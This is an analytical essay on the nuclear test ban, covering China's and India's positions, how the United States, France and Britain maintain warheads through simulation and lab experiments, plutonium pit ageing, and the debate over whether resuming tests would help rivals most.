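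In May 1998 India exploded five devices in three days. Outside scientists dispute how well the most powerful one worked. The government said the tests of 13 May were meant to generate data for improved computer simulation and to help India carry out subcritical experiments if needed. India was therefore seeking the same means of working on weapons without tests that it had criticised two years earlier. It then declared a moratorium, apparently satisfied that it had enough data for its immediate needs.

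### Why China signed anyway

China signed the ban in September 1996 even though it had said a ban would hold it down. The simplest explanation is that the ban would by then set China back much less than it would have in 1986. Kulacki writes that China stopped testing last because its designers needed more time to perfect a warhead small and light enough for a road-mobile intercontinental missile. They had finished those tests by the time China signed.

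China also wanted less from testing than the superpowers did. One of the American visitors suggested in 1993 that China had tested so little because it had few types of warhead, and Hu Side agreed. The Chinese participants said their country had never planned to match the United States and Russia. The only programme they mentioned that needed more tests was on insensitive high explosive, and they said a few would be enough. China reported success with the explosive in its last test.

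Refusing to sign would have hurt China diplomatically. In *克林顿政府对中国核试验可能产生的影响*, an article in a Fudan University journal, Shen (沈, 1993) expected Clinton's support for a halt and the wishes of the many states without nuclear weapons to combine to put pressure on China over its testing. After France finished its tests in January 1996, China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing. Signing ended that isolation and gave China a say in a treaty meant to restrain India and the United States.

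China signed the treaty but has never ratified it, and even a party could leave on six months' notice. The signature shows that China's leaders thought the ban was worth joining on balance, under terms they could later escape, but the ban could still have put China at a disadvantage.

The scientists' fear of a freeze was partly wrong. A test ban does not limit how many warheads a country can build from designs it has already tested, so it could not freeze the difference in numbers that Chen described. Hecker writes that China is now moving towards near-peer status with Russia and the United States in nuclear weapons. He still sees a limit on what China can design, and if the ban has held China down, it has done so through that limit.

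### Whether the ban bound the states with long records

The ban also limited the United States, which gave up the final tests its laboratories had requested. Its designers have since had to stay close to what they tested before 1992. But giving up one more test meant less to the United States, which had done about a thousand, than to China, which had done 45, provided that both would have used it for similar purposes. In this sense the ban restricted China more than the United States, and India most of all.

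The decision to ban even very-low-yield tests reduced the difference. Some American officials wanted the treaty to permit them, which would have favoured countries with long experience of such tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council records Hu Side's remark that keeping a test below the equivalent of 10 kilograms of explosive took a certain skill, and that a test meant to stay under this limit could sometimes release several dozen tons. The Chinese experts argued that a ban should cover all nuclear explosions, and the zero-yield standard that Clinton adopted in 1995 ruled out such tests for every country that observed it.

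Chen also expected a strict ban to weaken the leading states. He argued that every nuclear power would lose confidence in its warheads as time passed without tests, which would help move the world towards eliminating them, so the states with the most warheads had the most to lose. The American stewardship programme exists to prevent this loss of confidence, and its success would make the ban less even-handed than Chen had hoped. India's complaint about laboratory work concerned the same kind of research. Both objections therefore depend on how much simulation can help a country that has few tests of its own.

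## Can a state simulate warheads well without a large test record?

A state with enough money and skilled people can build supercomputers, fusion lasers and X-ray machines, and the test ban treaty allows all of them. The United States reads the treaty as also allowing subcritical experiments. But a state that obeys the ban cannot make new measurements of a complete warhead exploding. The strength of India's complaint that the treaty favoured countries with long test records therefore depends on how much a state needs such measurements.

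### What the United States has bought

The fastest American supercomputer, El Capitan at Livermore, exists mainly for weapons work. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), it is for maintaining an ageing stockpile and developing new warheads such as the W87-1 and W93. TOP500's twice-yearly supercomputer ranking lists it at 1.809 quintillion calculations a second on the standard benchmark, which involves solving a huge system of linear equations (*Highlights*, 2026).

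More speed improves a simulation less than one might expect. If designers halve the width of the pieces into which a weapons code divides a warhead, there are eight times as many pieces, and the time steps usually have to be half as long too. If h is the width of a piece,

computing work ∝ 1 / h⁴

so a computer has to be 16 times as fast to halve h. Smaller pieces also do nothing to supply physics that the code leaves out. For that, the laboratories need experiments.

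Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) compresses its fuel capsules with 192 laser beams. When it achieved ignition in December 2022, the fusion released more energy than the laser had delivered to the target. NIF had repeated ignition ten times by October 2025. In the record shot of April 2025, the laser delivered 2.08 megajoules and the fuel produced 8.6 megajoules (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The fuel's output equaled the energy of about two kilograms of TNT, and a 100-kiloton warhead would release roughly 50 million times as much.

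The record came from a better capsule that the laboratory developed with the help of simulation. Its shell is carbon, with a little tungsten added to shield the fuel from premature heating. In older capsules the tungsten sat in a layer with sharp edges, which in computer models could cause shell material to mix with the fuel. In the new capsules the concentration of tungsten rises and falls gradually. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that two experiments with the new capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design.

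However, the same capsule design had produced only 5 megajoules in February 2025, from almost the same laser energy. Livermore attributes the improvement in April to a better-made capsule and more accurate laser delivery. Small differences in manufacture and operation can evidently change the result by more than half, and a laboratory that had fired only one of the two shots would hardly have known this.

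The laser can also replace some kinds of nuclear test. Brunton (2026) reports in *National Ignition Facility Update*, a presentation by the facility's director, that a recent ignition shot supported certification of the W87-1's ability to keep working after exposure to radiation. The United States once studied such effects with nuclear explosions in tunnels, such as Diamond Sculls. Other shots measure how strongly very hot matter absorbs radiation, which weapons codes need as an input. Brunton says that there are very few data for checking existing models of this absorption, and that NIF is now re-examining unexpected results from an earlier machine. On questions like these, a laboratory can get new, repeatable data that nuclear tests may never have provided.

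These facilities need constant spending. Damage to NIF's optics forced Livermore to temporarily limit the laser to 1.9 megajoules. An upgrade planned for 2032 would raise the laser's limit to 2.6 megajoules and fusion yields to more than 30 megajoules. GAO estimates that it would cost $470 million to $1 billion. Brunton's longer plan includes a successor with yields above 200 megajoules to "close stockpile capability gaps", so Livermore sees gaps that NIF cannot fill. Even 200 megajoules is only the energy of about 50 kilograms of TNT.

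Lasers reveal little about how the plutonium in a primary behaves when a chemical explosive compresses it. The United States studies this in subcritical experiments, in tunnels almost 1,000 feet below the Nevada desert. In *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), the Los Alamos physicist Chris Frankle calls these experiments "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium" in the absence of full-scale tests. Since 2003, a pair of X-ray machines named Cygnus has photographed the moving metal. Los Alamos and its partners are building two more instruments. Zeus will use neutrons to measure how close the plutonium comes to a self-sustaining reaction. Scorpius, a 400-foot accelerator due in the early 2030s, will take a series of X-ray images near the end of the implosion, a stage scientists still have questions about.

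The experiments are rare. In May 2024 NNSA, the agency within the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme, announced the 34th in almost 27 years. The United States carried out more nuclear tests than that in a typical year of the 1960s. No later experiment was known by November 2025 (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to begin a series of five in early 2026, and its test director had been preparing for it since 2018. In 2023 GAO found that weak risk management in one of the projects behind the new instruments had caused delays and higher costs.

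Exchange Monitor reports that the laboratories still compare subcritical results with data from the old nuclear tests. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, confidence rises as experiments get closer to real conditions. By this reasoning, a state without full-scale test results has to extrapolate further from its experiments to a working warhead.

Machine learning could in principle reduce the need for test data. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) lists it among the methods the laboratories combine with simulation to design, certify and assess warheads. One use is to train a model on many simulations so that it can estimate the result of another almost at once. insideHPC reported that Livermore researchers predicted the 2022 ignition days before the shot, using an AI model trained on simulations and then corrected with results from earlier laser shots.

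The test record is a warhead's equivalent of those earlier shots. Even about a thousand tests is a small training set for machine learning, so any such model has to learn mostly from simulations. If a state has a faulty code and few tests to correct it with, its model will run faster than the code but repeat its faults.

### What China has built

China has bought many of the same things. Its Shenguang-III laser is in Mianyang, the Sichuan city where the Chinese weapons laboratory is based. It has 48 beams and can deliver about 180 kilojoules, less than a tenth of NIF's energy. In January 2025 Reuters reported that satellite images showed a much larger fusion facility under construction in the same city. Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the American organisation CNA, identified four outlying arms that could house lasers and a central experiment hall about 50 per cent bigger than NIF's.

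The size of a building is weak evidence of what the laser inside will achieve. NIF was completed in 2009 and took another 13 years to reach ignition, which China has not announced achieving. Chinese physicists may need less time because they now know that ignition is possible and roughly how much laser energy it takes.

China also seems to conduct a large number of laboratory experiments. In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported, citing a document from the weapons laboratory, that China had carried out about 200 experiments simulating the physics of a nuclear blast between September 2014 and December 2017, or about five a month. The newspaper put the American total at about 50 for 2012 to 2017, or less than one a month. But such counts can treat a small shot at a metal sample and a full mock implosion as one experiment each, so they are better evidence of how busy the laboratories are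 than of how much they learn.

The United States no longer has a clear lead in computing. In June 2026 LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, displaced El Capitan at the top of the TOP500 ranking with 2.198 quintillion calculations a second. TOP500 (2026) still ranked LineShine first in November. LineShine is about 22 per cent faster on the standard benchmark. By the formula above, that would allow a simulation to use pieces only about 5 per cent narrower. El Capitan is more than twice as fast on a benchmark that permits less precise arithmetic for part of the work.

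Nobody has shown publicly that LineShine runs warhead simulations. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Shenzhen centre and six other Chinese organisations, which it accused of supporting military modernisation or weapons of mass destruction programmes. The TOP500 ranking is an unreliable guide to Chinese computing because operators choose whether to enter their machines. China's entries fell from 63 to 46 in the first half of 2025, a year before a machine from Shenzhen appeared on the list as the world's fastest.

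Although the weapons laboratory itself has been under American export restrictions since 1997, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the laboratory had obtained American-made chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. Such restrictions can make computing more expensive, but judging by LineShine, they no longer keep China from building very fast computers.

China and the United States differ much less in their simulation tools than in their test records. This does not mean that China can simulate new warheads as well as the United States can, though it does have results from modern designs it tested in the 1990s. No one outside China knows whether it has since certified a substantially different warhead by simulation.

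### France's last six tests

France is the clearest case of a state that used a last round of tests to prepare for the end of testing. President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992. In June 1995 his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of up to eight tests, after which France would rely on simulation and sign the test ban treaty. The decision provoked protests and boycotts around the world. France carried out six of the tests in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, then closed and dismantled the site. It ratified the treaty in April 1998.

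One of the six tests checked the TN 75, a submarine warhead that France was about to deploy. Others collected data for the simulation programme and tried out what French designers call robust charges, which are less sensitive to small changes in materials or manufacture. The designers accepted a less refined device to get a larger margin, so their simulations could be less exact.

France then developed two warheads from these tested designs, an airborne one that entered service in 2009 and a submarine one that followed in 2016. It never exploded either in its final form. The French Atomic Energy Commission, which designs the country's warheads, says simulation guarantees their performance.

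The French simulation programme had three parts: supercomputers, an X-ray machine to photograph mock implosions, and the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux, a counterpart to NIF. The X-ray machine was working by about 2000, but the full laser carried out its first experiments only in October 2014, five years after the airborne warhead had entered service. French scientists had a smaller prototype before then, but they certified the new warhead without a large fusion laser, which suggests that past test results were more important to them than the laser.

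France's experience suggests that a state does not need a test record as large as the American one to simulate warheads well, since France conducted about a fifth as many tests as the United States. However, it had already conducted 204 when Chirac took office, and its experts still wanted more before relying on simulation. The last six tests were useful partly because the designers already had a long record and knew what was missing from it.

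Outsiders cannot check the French claim of success. The organisation that designed the warheads also certified them, and nobody has exploded one to check the simulations. The same is true of American certification, but France has only one design laboratory, so no rival laboratory can review its work as Livermore and Los Alamos review each other's.

### India's disputed result

India also presented its last tests as a basis for simulation. On 11 May 1998 it exploded three devices at once: a two-stage device with a claimed yield of 45 kilotons, a fission device of about 15 kilotons and a much smaller one. It set off two more small explosions on 13 May. R. Chidambaram, who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission, later said that the results allowed India to build weapons of up to 200 kilotons.

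Foreign seismologists soon doubted the claimed yields. They estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its seismic magnitude, m. A formula fitted to Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, with yield Y in kilotons, is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

India claimed a total yield of about 60 kilotons for its 11 May tests, or a magnitude of 5.8 by the formula. International networks measured about 5.2, which corresponds to 10 kilotons. Indian scientists preferred a magnitude of 5.4 and argued that the simultaneous explosions had partly cancelled out each other's waves. They also disputed that the formula suited the rock at their site.

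Overestimating the seismic magnitude by 0.2 nearly doubles the estimated yield, and the same explosion shakes the ground less in some kinds of rock than in others. Seismic data therefore cast doubt on India's claimed total yield but cannot determine the yield of any one of the three devices that exploded together.

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated preparations for the 1998 tests for India's defence research organisation, made the same charge, saying that the two-stage device had fallen well short of its intended yield. He said that his organisation's instruments had recorded too little ground motion. He also said that the explosion had left its shaft and the equipment above it largely intact, while the supposedly weaker fission device had produced a crater. He concluded that India needed further tests and should not sign the treaty.

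Chidambaram and Anil Kakodkar, who by then headed the Atomic Energy Commission, rejected this, arguing that several independent measurements, including those of radioactive products found underground, confirmed the official yield. But P. K. Iyengar, an earlier head of the commission, had also suspected that the second stage burned only partly. The government stood by its figures and has not released enough data for outsiders to tell who is right.

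Santhanam's claim deserves some weight because he had access to measurements that foreign critics lacked, and the claim is consistent with the low seismic estimates. However, he had not designed the device, and he wanted India to keep the right to test. The officials who answered him knew more about the design but were defending their own work. The device seems more likely than not to have underperformed, but the public evidence is not enough to determine by how much.

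The dispute over the yield harms simulation more than a low yield would. Suppose a code predicts 45 kilotons for the device. If the device produced 45, the code may need no correction. If it produced 25, the designers should multiply the code's prediction by 0.56, and a warhead designed for 200 kilotons might give about 110. A correction this large would suggest the code misses something important, so the warhead's true yield could be much lower still. Scientists can learn a lot from a failed test if they know it failed and have good measurements of how. A wrong official result would lead them to adjust their code in the wrong direction.

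Even if the Indian device worked perfectly, India would learn little from one success about how close the device had come to failing. The same NIF capsule design, for example, has produced two very different results. India can be more confident in its simple fission weapons. It tested such devices in 1974 and 1998, and few people doubt that they work. It could rely on these for deterrence, but each warhead would have a lower yield than India claims it can achieve.

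### Britain's use of the American record

Britain has conducted as many nuclear tests as China by the usual count, but it can draw on data from many more. Under their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, Britain and the United States exchange classified information about warhead design. After their joint nuclear tests ended, British scientists took part in subcritical experiments in Nevada in 2002 and 2006, and they have used American lasers for experiments.

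Analysts generally think Britain's Trident warhead closely resembles the American W76. If so, American test results from that design family are directly useful for checking British simulations. In 2020 the British government announced a replacement warhead, which it is developing in parallel with the American W93 and does not intend to test. It is secret how much American test data British designers may see, so their success would not prove that Britain's own 45 tests are enough.

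France has had outside help too. In 1989 Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed that since the 1970s American officials had advised French weapons designers, partly by telling them whether they were on the right track. Under a 2010 treaty, France and Britain also share an X-ray facility at Valduc in Burgundy, though each keeps the results of its own experiments secret.

A country can use its test record to help an ally without sharing all the data. Just warning the ally that an approach will fail can sometimes save it several tests.

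### How many tests, and of what kind

The public evidence is uneven, because states have attempted different things and the most important results are secret.

| State | Tests | What it has done or plans without further tests | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | Refurbished old warheads; plans the newly made W87-1 | The W87-1 is not yet finished |
| France | 210 | Deployed two new warheads based on tested designs | The organisation that designed them certified them |
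| Britain | 45 | Kept its Trident warhead in service; is developing a replacement | How much American data it uses |
| China | 45 or 46 | Deployed designs tested in the 1990s | Whether it has certified anything substantially different |
| India | 3 | Claims it can build warheads of up to 200 kilotons | Whether its two-stage device worked |

Simple arithmetic explains why a handful of results is too few. If designers use n independent test results to set k adjustable quantities in a code, the number left over to check it is

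n − k

If a simulation has four adjustments and ten test results to match, six results can still expose an error, but a simulation with one adjustment and one result has no such check. One well-instrumented explosion can supply several results, so a state can have more results than tests. Better laboratory experiments can reduce the number of adjustments, because a property of plutonium that has been measured no longer needs adjusting. Lasers and subcritical experiments partly replace tests in this way.

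A state needs some test data as long as nobody can be sure that its code includes every important effect. At least a few results must come from complete devices similar to the warhead being simulated, with well-measured, undisputed yields. Ideally, some of those tests also varied the design enough to show how much it could change and still work. France's last test series came closer to meeting these conditions than India's did.

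A state that only wants to keep building a warhead it has already tested needs few further test results. Certifying a modestly different two-stage warhead seems to require a family of related tests. Every state that has credibly done this, or is trying to, has conducted at least 45 tests or has access to another country's data. Many of those tests had other purposes, though, so the minimum may be much lower. Even the American test record may not be enough to certify a warhead unlike anything its designers have exploded.

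## Does the American test record lose value with time?

The United States has added no tests to its record since September 1992, and it has lost some of what made the record useful. Many of the designers who took part in the tests have retired, and some of the test films are decomposing. The plutonium in American warheads is older than nearly all the plutonium the country ever exploded, and the factory that made it has closed.

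### Skill that nobody wrote down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing warheads depends partly on tacit knowledge, which, like riding a bicycle, people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words. If design work stopped and the old designers trained no successors, later designers would have to reinvent part of the craft, even if they had every document.

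This claim comes from interviews that MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines*. He and Spinardi, both at the University of Edinburgh, spoke to nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories, most of them American. The interviewees thought a new designer needed five years to become useful and about ten to learn the job properly. One counted about 50 good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but failed because the subject was "too dynamic."

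Much of a weapon designer's skill lay in knowing which parts of a computer code to trust and which small flaws in a warhead mattered. In the late 1980s, factories sent Livermore's designers 150 to 200 reports a month for each weapon system, asking whether a nicked or scratched part was still good enough.

In Strategic Study India's *In Alarming New Study, Nuclear Lab Scientists Question U.S. Weapons' Performance* (2018), the retired vice admiral Robert Monroe claimed that the laboratories had virtually no one left who had designed and tested a weapon. Monroe wants to resume testing and gives no figures. But a designer who joined a laboratory at 25 and had ten years' experience when testing ended would be 69 in 2026, which suggests that few such people are still working.

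Designers who had lived through the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people began to believe the computer codes completely, especially younger staff whose senior colleagues had left. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that designers had badly underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. By the 1990s designers thought they understood that effect, but they also considered the weapons of 1961 more forgiving than modern ones.

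Today's designers do get some experience of seeing their predictions fail. Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories use simulations and laboratory experiments to train a new generation to maintain devices they cannot test. Those who expected the National Ignition Facility to ignite a fuel capsule soon after it opened were wrong, and had more than ten years to learn to distrust their codes. However, experience with fuel capsules may not teach them which flaws matter in a warhead.

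Without unwritten skill, a rival can also do less with a stolen record. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb later used at Nagasaki. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995) points out that Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Part of the delay came from producing the plutonium. American designers who never saw a test also have to work largely from documents, so the United States loses some of its advantage as the people who made the record leave.

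### Rescuing the films

The United States filmed its 210 atmospheric tests with several high-speed cameras each, and about 10,000 of the films ended up in vaults around the country. Murray (2017), in *Summary of the Atmospheric Test Data (Film Scanning and Re-Analysis) Project*, estimates that the film material lasts at most 100 years. A few films are already beyond recovery. Copying a film onto new film changes the image unpredictably and makes the copy scientifically worthless, so a Livermore team under the physicist Greg Spriggs has been scanning the originals.

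The films matter because the growth of a fireball reveals the yield. For the early stage of an explosion in air, a standard approximation is

E ≈ ρR⁵ / t²

where E is the energy released, ρ the density of the air, and R the radius of the fireball at time t. Small errors in measurement become large errors in yield. If an analyst measures the radius 5 per cent too large, the yield comes out 28 per cent too high. If the camera ran 10 per cent faster than the analyst assumed, the yield comes out 17 per cent too low.

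Both mistakes were easy to make at the time. The company that shot the films employed about 1,000 analysts, who projected single frames onto a grid and measured them by eye. Camera speeds also varied. Spriggs's software finds a film's true speed in about five minutes, compared with eight hours by hand.

According to *Physicist declassifies rescued nuclear test films* (2017), a Livermore announcement, Spriggs found some published results were wrong by 20 or perhaps 30 per cent. By then his team had found about 6,500 films, scanned 4,200 and reanalysed 400 to 500. Murray expected the project to make yield estimates up to ten times as precise, but Livermore did not announce corrected yields for particular tests.

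An error of this size could mislead anyone who uses the old results to check a code. In the earlier calibration example, a code predicted 80, the test gave 100, and the designer multiplied by 1.25 to make them agree. If the recorded 100 was 25 per cent too high, the true output was 80 and the code's original prediction was correct. Correcting the record can therefore make it more valuable than it was when testing ended.

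Only the owner of the original films can do this work. Livermore has put some of them on YouTube, but the public versions are smaller and leave out the timing information that outsiders would need to calculate a yield properly. The benefit for today's warheads is probably modest, though, because their designers relied mainly on later underground tests, which produced no visible fireball to film.

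### Plutonium older than the tests

Hecker worries most about the pit, the plutonium core of a warhead's primary. In a November 2025 essay reproduced in Vandenbroeck's *Nuclear Testing*, Hecker explains that plutonium ages from the inside as well as from the surface. Its atoms decay into other elements and produce helium, some of which collects in microscopic bubbles. Each decay also drives a uranium atom through the metal, disturbing the metal's crystal structure.

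The main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so only about 0.14 per cent of it decays in 50 years. It remains an open question how the accumulated damage from that decay changes the way the metal behaves when explosives compress it.

The test record contains little evidence about how warheads age, because the United States regularly replaced its warheads with new designs during the Cold War and so exploded few old ones. Hecker regrets that the Clinton administration gave up the final tests the 1992 law allowed, because some of them could have examined ageing. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made pits until 1989, so even its youngest pits are now about 37 years old.

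JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, has reviewed the problem several times. JASON (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin, which differs from one weapon to another. In the invented units used earlier, a warhead with a margin of 3 and an uncertainty of 1.5 can lose half its margin before the ratio falls to 1. This takes 100 years if ageing removes 0.015 units a year, but only 50 if it removes 0.03. The estimated lifetime therefore depends heavily on a rate that scientists must infer from laboratory measurements.

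Estimates of how long plutonium pits last have been mostly reassuring so far. In 2006 the Department of Energy announced that studies by Livermore and Los Alamos put the minimum lifetime at 85 years or more. JASON reviewed the question that year and found that most types of primary should last more than 100 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*.

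A Senate committee later asked for another assessment, which was too large for one summer's work, so JASON first wrote a short letter, *Pit Aging* (2019). According to Exchange Monitor, JASON saw no "impending issues for the stockpile" but urged the government to start making pits again "as expeditiously as possible", two messages that are hard to reconcile. The Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020) criticised the letter for stating conclusions without much support. NNSA nevertheless used the letter to help justify its production plans.

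The full study followed in 2026 and found that pits were "aging slowly", though, according to its summary, NNSA had begun to see some effects of ageing in 2010. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production*, Dylan Spaulding, a scientist who opposes the rush to make new pits, said the study confirmed that NNSA had other options.

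Hecker's view that pit lifetimes are uncertain may now be somewhat too pessimistic, because he wrote before the 2026 study appeared. But JASON could not draw on tests of very old pits either. The Cipher Brief's *What's Impacting Assurance in the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile?* reports that in 2014 both design laboratories identified a gap in their ability to evaluate how plutonium performs. The new X-ray and neutron instruments under construction in Nevada are meant to narrow that gap. Until those instruments work, slow ageing is a well-supported inference that nobody has checked in a complete warhead.

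### Making the same part twice

Replacing old parts solves the problem of ageing only if the new parts match those in the tests, and matching them can be difficult. NNSA learned this with Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. When NNSA needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the W76, it had few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. GAO reported in 2009 that the trouble had added $69 million to the programme's costs and delayed it by about a year.

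Los Alamos later explained that the original process had left an essential impurity in the material, which modern equipment removed. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes from them might not have helped. NNSA eventually made usable Fogbank again without a nuclear test, so this kind of loss can be temporary. But engineers might not have noticed a subtler difference, and the old test results would then have come from a slightly different warhead.

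Pits are a bigger problem. Since Rocky Flats closed, the United States has made very few, all at Los Alamos. Hecker writes that every attempt to build an adequate factory has met political opposition or run into long delays and cost overruns. The plan adopted in 2018 is for Los Alamos to make 30 pits a year and a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina to make 50. NNSA's goal, as quoted by Senator Warren's office, is to reach at least 80 a year "as close to" 2030 as possible. In 2021 NNSA conceded that Savannah River would not be ready by 2030.

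The United States has about 3,700 warheads. Making a new pit for each would take 46 years at 80 a year. Even if the factories reached that rate in 2030, they would not finish until about 2076, when the youngest Rocky Flats pits will be 87 years old. That is just past the laboratories' minimum estimate of 85 years, but within the 100 that JASON expected for most types. At 30 a year the job would take 123 years, longer than either estimate. Slow ageing therefore makes the delays tolerable for now, but the country still needs a working factory, although a smaller arsenal would need fewer pits.

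New pits can also reduce the relevance of the test record. The Cipher Brief reported that the W87-1's pit would differ from the one in today's land-based missiles. Designers may have tested a similar pit, but a factory that has never made this one before will use different equipment and workers.

Since the 1980s, the United States has lost many of its experienced weapon designers and most of its ability to make pits, which weakens an old argument against testing. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Ray Kidder was the only Livermore designer who publicly rejected his laboratory's case for further tests in that decade. He argued that the judgement of experienced designers and the rebuilding of warheads to their original form would keep the stockpile reliable.

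### Is the basis for certification eroding?

Hopkins and Sharp, two veterans of Los Alamos, think the changes add up to a serious problem. In *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (2019), they accept that stewardship has greatly advanced the understanding of nuclear weapons, but argue that the basis for judging whether the warheads will work is eroding.

Hopkins and Sharp start from the fact that almost all the old test data come from newly made devices. Reproducing those data shows that a code can describe new warheads. Nobody can know whether it also describes aged or refurbished ones, because there are no test results to compare its output with. They allow that scientists may one day write a code that does, but they think only a series of correct predictions about real explosions could prove it, and a country that does not test cannot produce such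 a series.

Hopkins and Sharp argue that even small changes in a warhead's parts can matter. Cold War warheads have such small margins that a minor defect could seriously impair their performance, and it is difficult to know in advance which defects would. Inspectors can find a changed part but cannot see how it would affect the yield. Hopkins and Sharp conclude that certification once rested on direct evidence that a warhead worked and now rests on "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance."

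John Browne, who directed Los Alamos from 1997 to 2003, replies in *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability* that the laboratories have certified the stockpile every year since 1997, and he calls stewardship highly successful. He agrees that new tests would increase confidence, but fears they would lead other countries to test too. He also considers the warning serious enough for an independent group to examine. Miller made a similar recommendation in 2025.

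The laboratories used to be less confident. AAAS (2007), a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, began because NNSA and the laboratories had expressed concern that stewardship might be inadequate. They were promoting the Reliable Replacement Warhead at the time, which gave them a reason to stress the weaknesses of the old warheads. They now have a reason to stress the strength of their methods.

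Hopkins and Sharp are right that no experiment has settled the matter, but they make the past sound more certain than it was. Miller's account shows that certification always involved extrapolating from the tests. Shank (2013) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the challenge of the coming decades was to certify aged weapons, some of which had never been tested in their current form. As warheads change, laboratories must extrapolate further from the tests, but a better understanding of the physics makes extrapolation more reliable, and nobody outside the laboratories can tell which effect is larger.

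Hecker thinks stewardship has led to "an improved understanding but not necessarily improved confidence." For example, if physicists discover an effect that their code had left out, they understand the warhead better but may have to raise their estimate of the uncertainty from 1.5 to 2. Their earlier confidence was mistaken, as it was with the energy balance problem before anyone noticed it.

Even if confidence in American warheads is falling, the American lead may not be shrinking. China last tested in 1996, so its designers are retiring and its tested warheads are ageing too. The clearest difference is that the United States, unlike Russia, cannot replace old warheads with new copies in large numbers. More test data would not fix this weakness in American industry.

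### Did the moratorium freeze the warheads instead of the lead?

Schneider goes much further than Hopkins and Sharp, arguing in April 2026 that the end of testing froze the performance of American weapons. Since 1992, he writes, the United States has not improved its yield-to-weight ratios or developed advanced weapons with specially tailored effects, while China has moved from a clearly inferior position to at least near parity. On this view, the halt was supposed to preserve the American lead but held back only the United States.

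He is right that American yield-to-weight ratios have not improved. However, the decision to stop developing new types of warhead was separate from the decision to stop testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Project for the CTBT*, President George H. W. Bush announced it in 1992, the same year Congress suspended testing. Later projects mostly had aims other than more yield for less weight.

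| Project | Main aim | Yield for weight |
|---|---|---|
| Low-yield bomb, studied in the 1990s | Less damage around the target | Not a priority |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead, 2005–2009 | Larger margins, better safety, easier manufacture | Designers were willing to reduce it |
| Low-yield Trident warhead, deployed from 2019 | A smaller explosion from a submarine missile | Lower |
| W87-1, due in 2033 | A newly made warhead for the Sentinel missile | Roughly unchanged |

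Mother Jones (1995) found budget papers and Air Force documents describing a "low-collateral damage" bomb for the B-2. A Livermore designer had also discussed a weapon that could penetrate the ground and destroy a bunker, and Congress temporarily outlawed laboratory work on such weapons. So there was interest in weapons with tailored effects, but both politics and the lack of tests held it back. The United States could still obtain one such effect without a nuclear test, as it did by modifying an existing Trident warhead to produce a low yield. The government regarded the modified warhead as an improvement, although its yield-to-weight ratio is worse than the original's.

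The Arms Control Association says there is no military requirement for new capabilities that might need testing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because officers have little reason to request a warhead they know they cannot get. In 1958, when testing was still possible, the Joint Chiefs asked for several new kinds. But the United States also has less to gain from higher yield-to-weight ratios than it once did, because its designs are already very efficient and more accurate missiles have reduced the need for yield.

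Schneider's account of how China caught up also fits poorly with the figures he uses. Zhang's estimates put China's 1992 warhead fairly close to its American counterpart. If these estimates are right, China had less catching up to do than Schneider suggests, and it made the rest of its measured progress while it was still testing openly and the United States was not. This is evidence that a one-sided halt does not protect a lead, but it is weak evidence about a halt that both sides observe. Schneider offers no performance figures for the period after 1996 that are as well supported as Zhang's.

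His thesis is stronger as a warning about the future. If the United States needed a much lighter warhead, or one with effects it had never tested, its old data might not be enough to certify the design. Until then, the freeze has mainly prevented improvements that the country was not trying to make.

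## Who would learn most if testing resumed, openly or in secret?

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", because of other countries' testing programmes. He did not name the countries or say what kind of test he meant. Critics quickly returned to the argument that if the United States is ahead because rivals cannot add to their short test records, new tests should help those rivals most.

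### The prediction that China would gain most

In a November 2025 essay, which Vandenbroeck reproduces, Hecker thinks China would probably learn the most from renewed testing, because it carried out only a few tests in the 1990s on the warheads it has now and could use new results as it expands its arsenal. He accepts that full-scale tests would also answer some pressing American questions about aged and newly made plutonium pits. The essay seems to be the one Foreign Affairs published that month. Ground News' *Lessons From Los Alamos* (2025) gives the magazine's one-line summary, that America has the most to lose from restarting tests.

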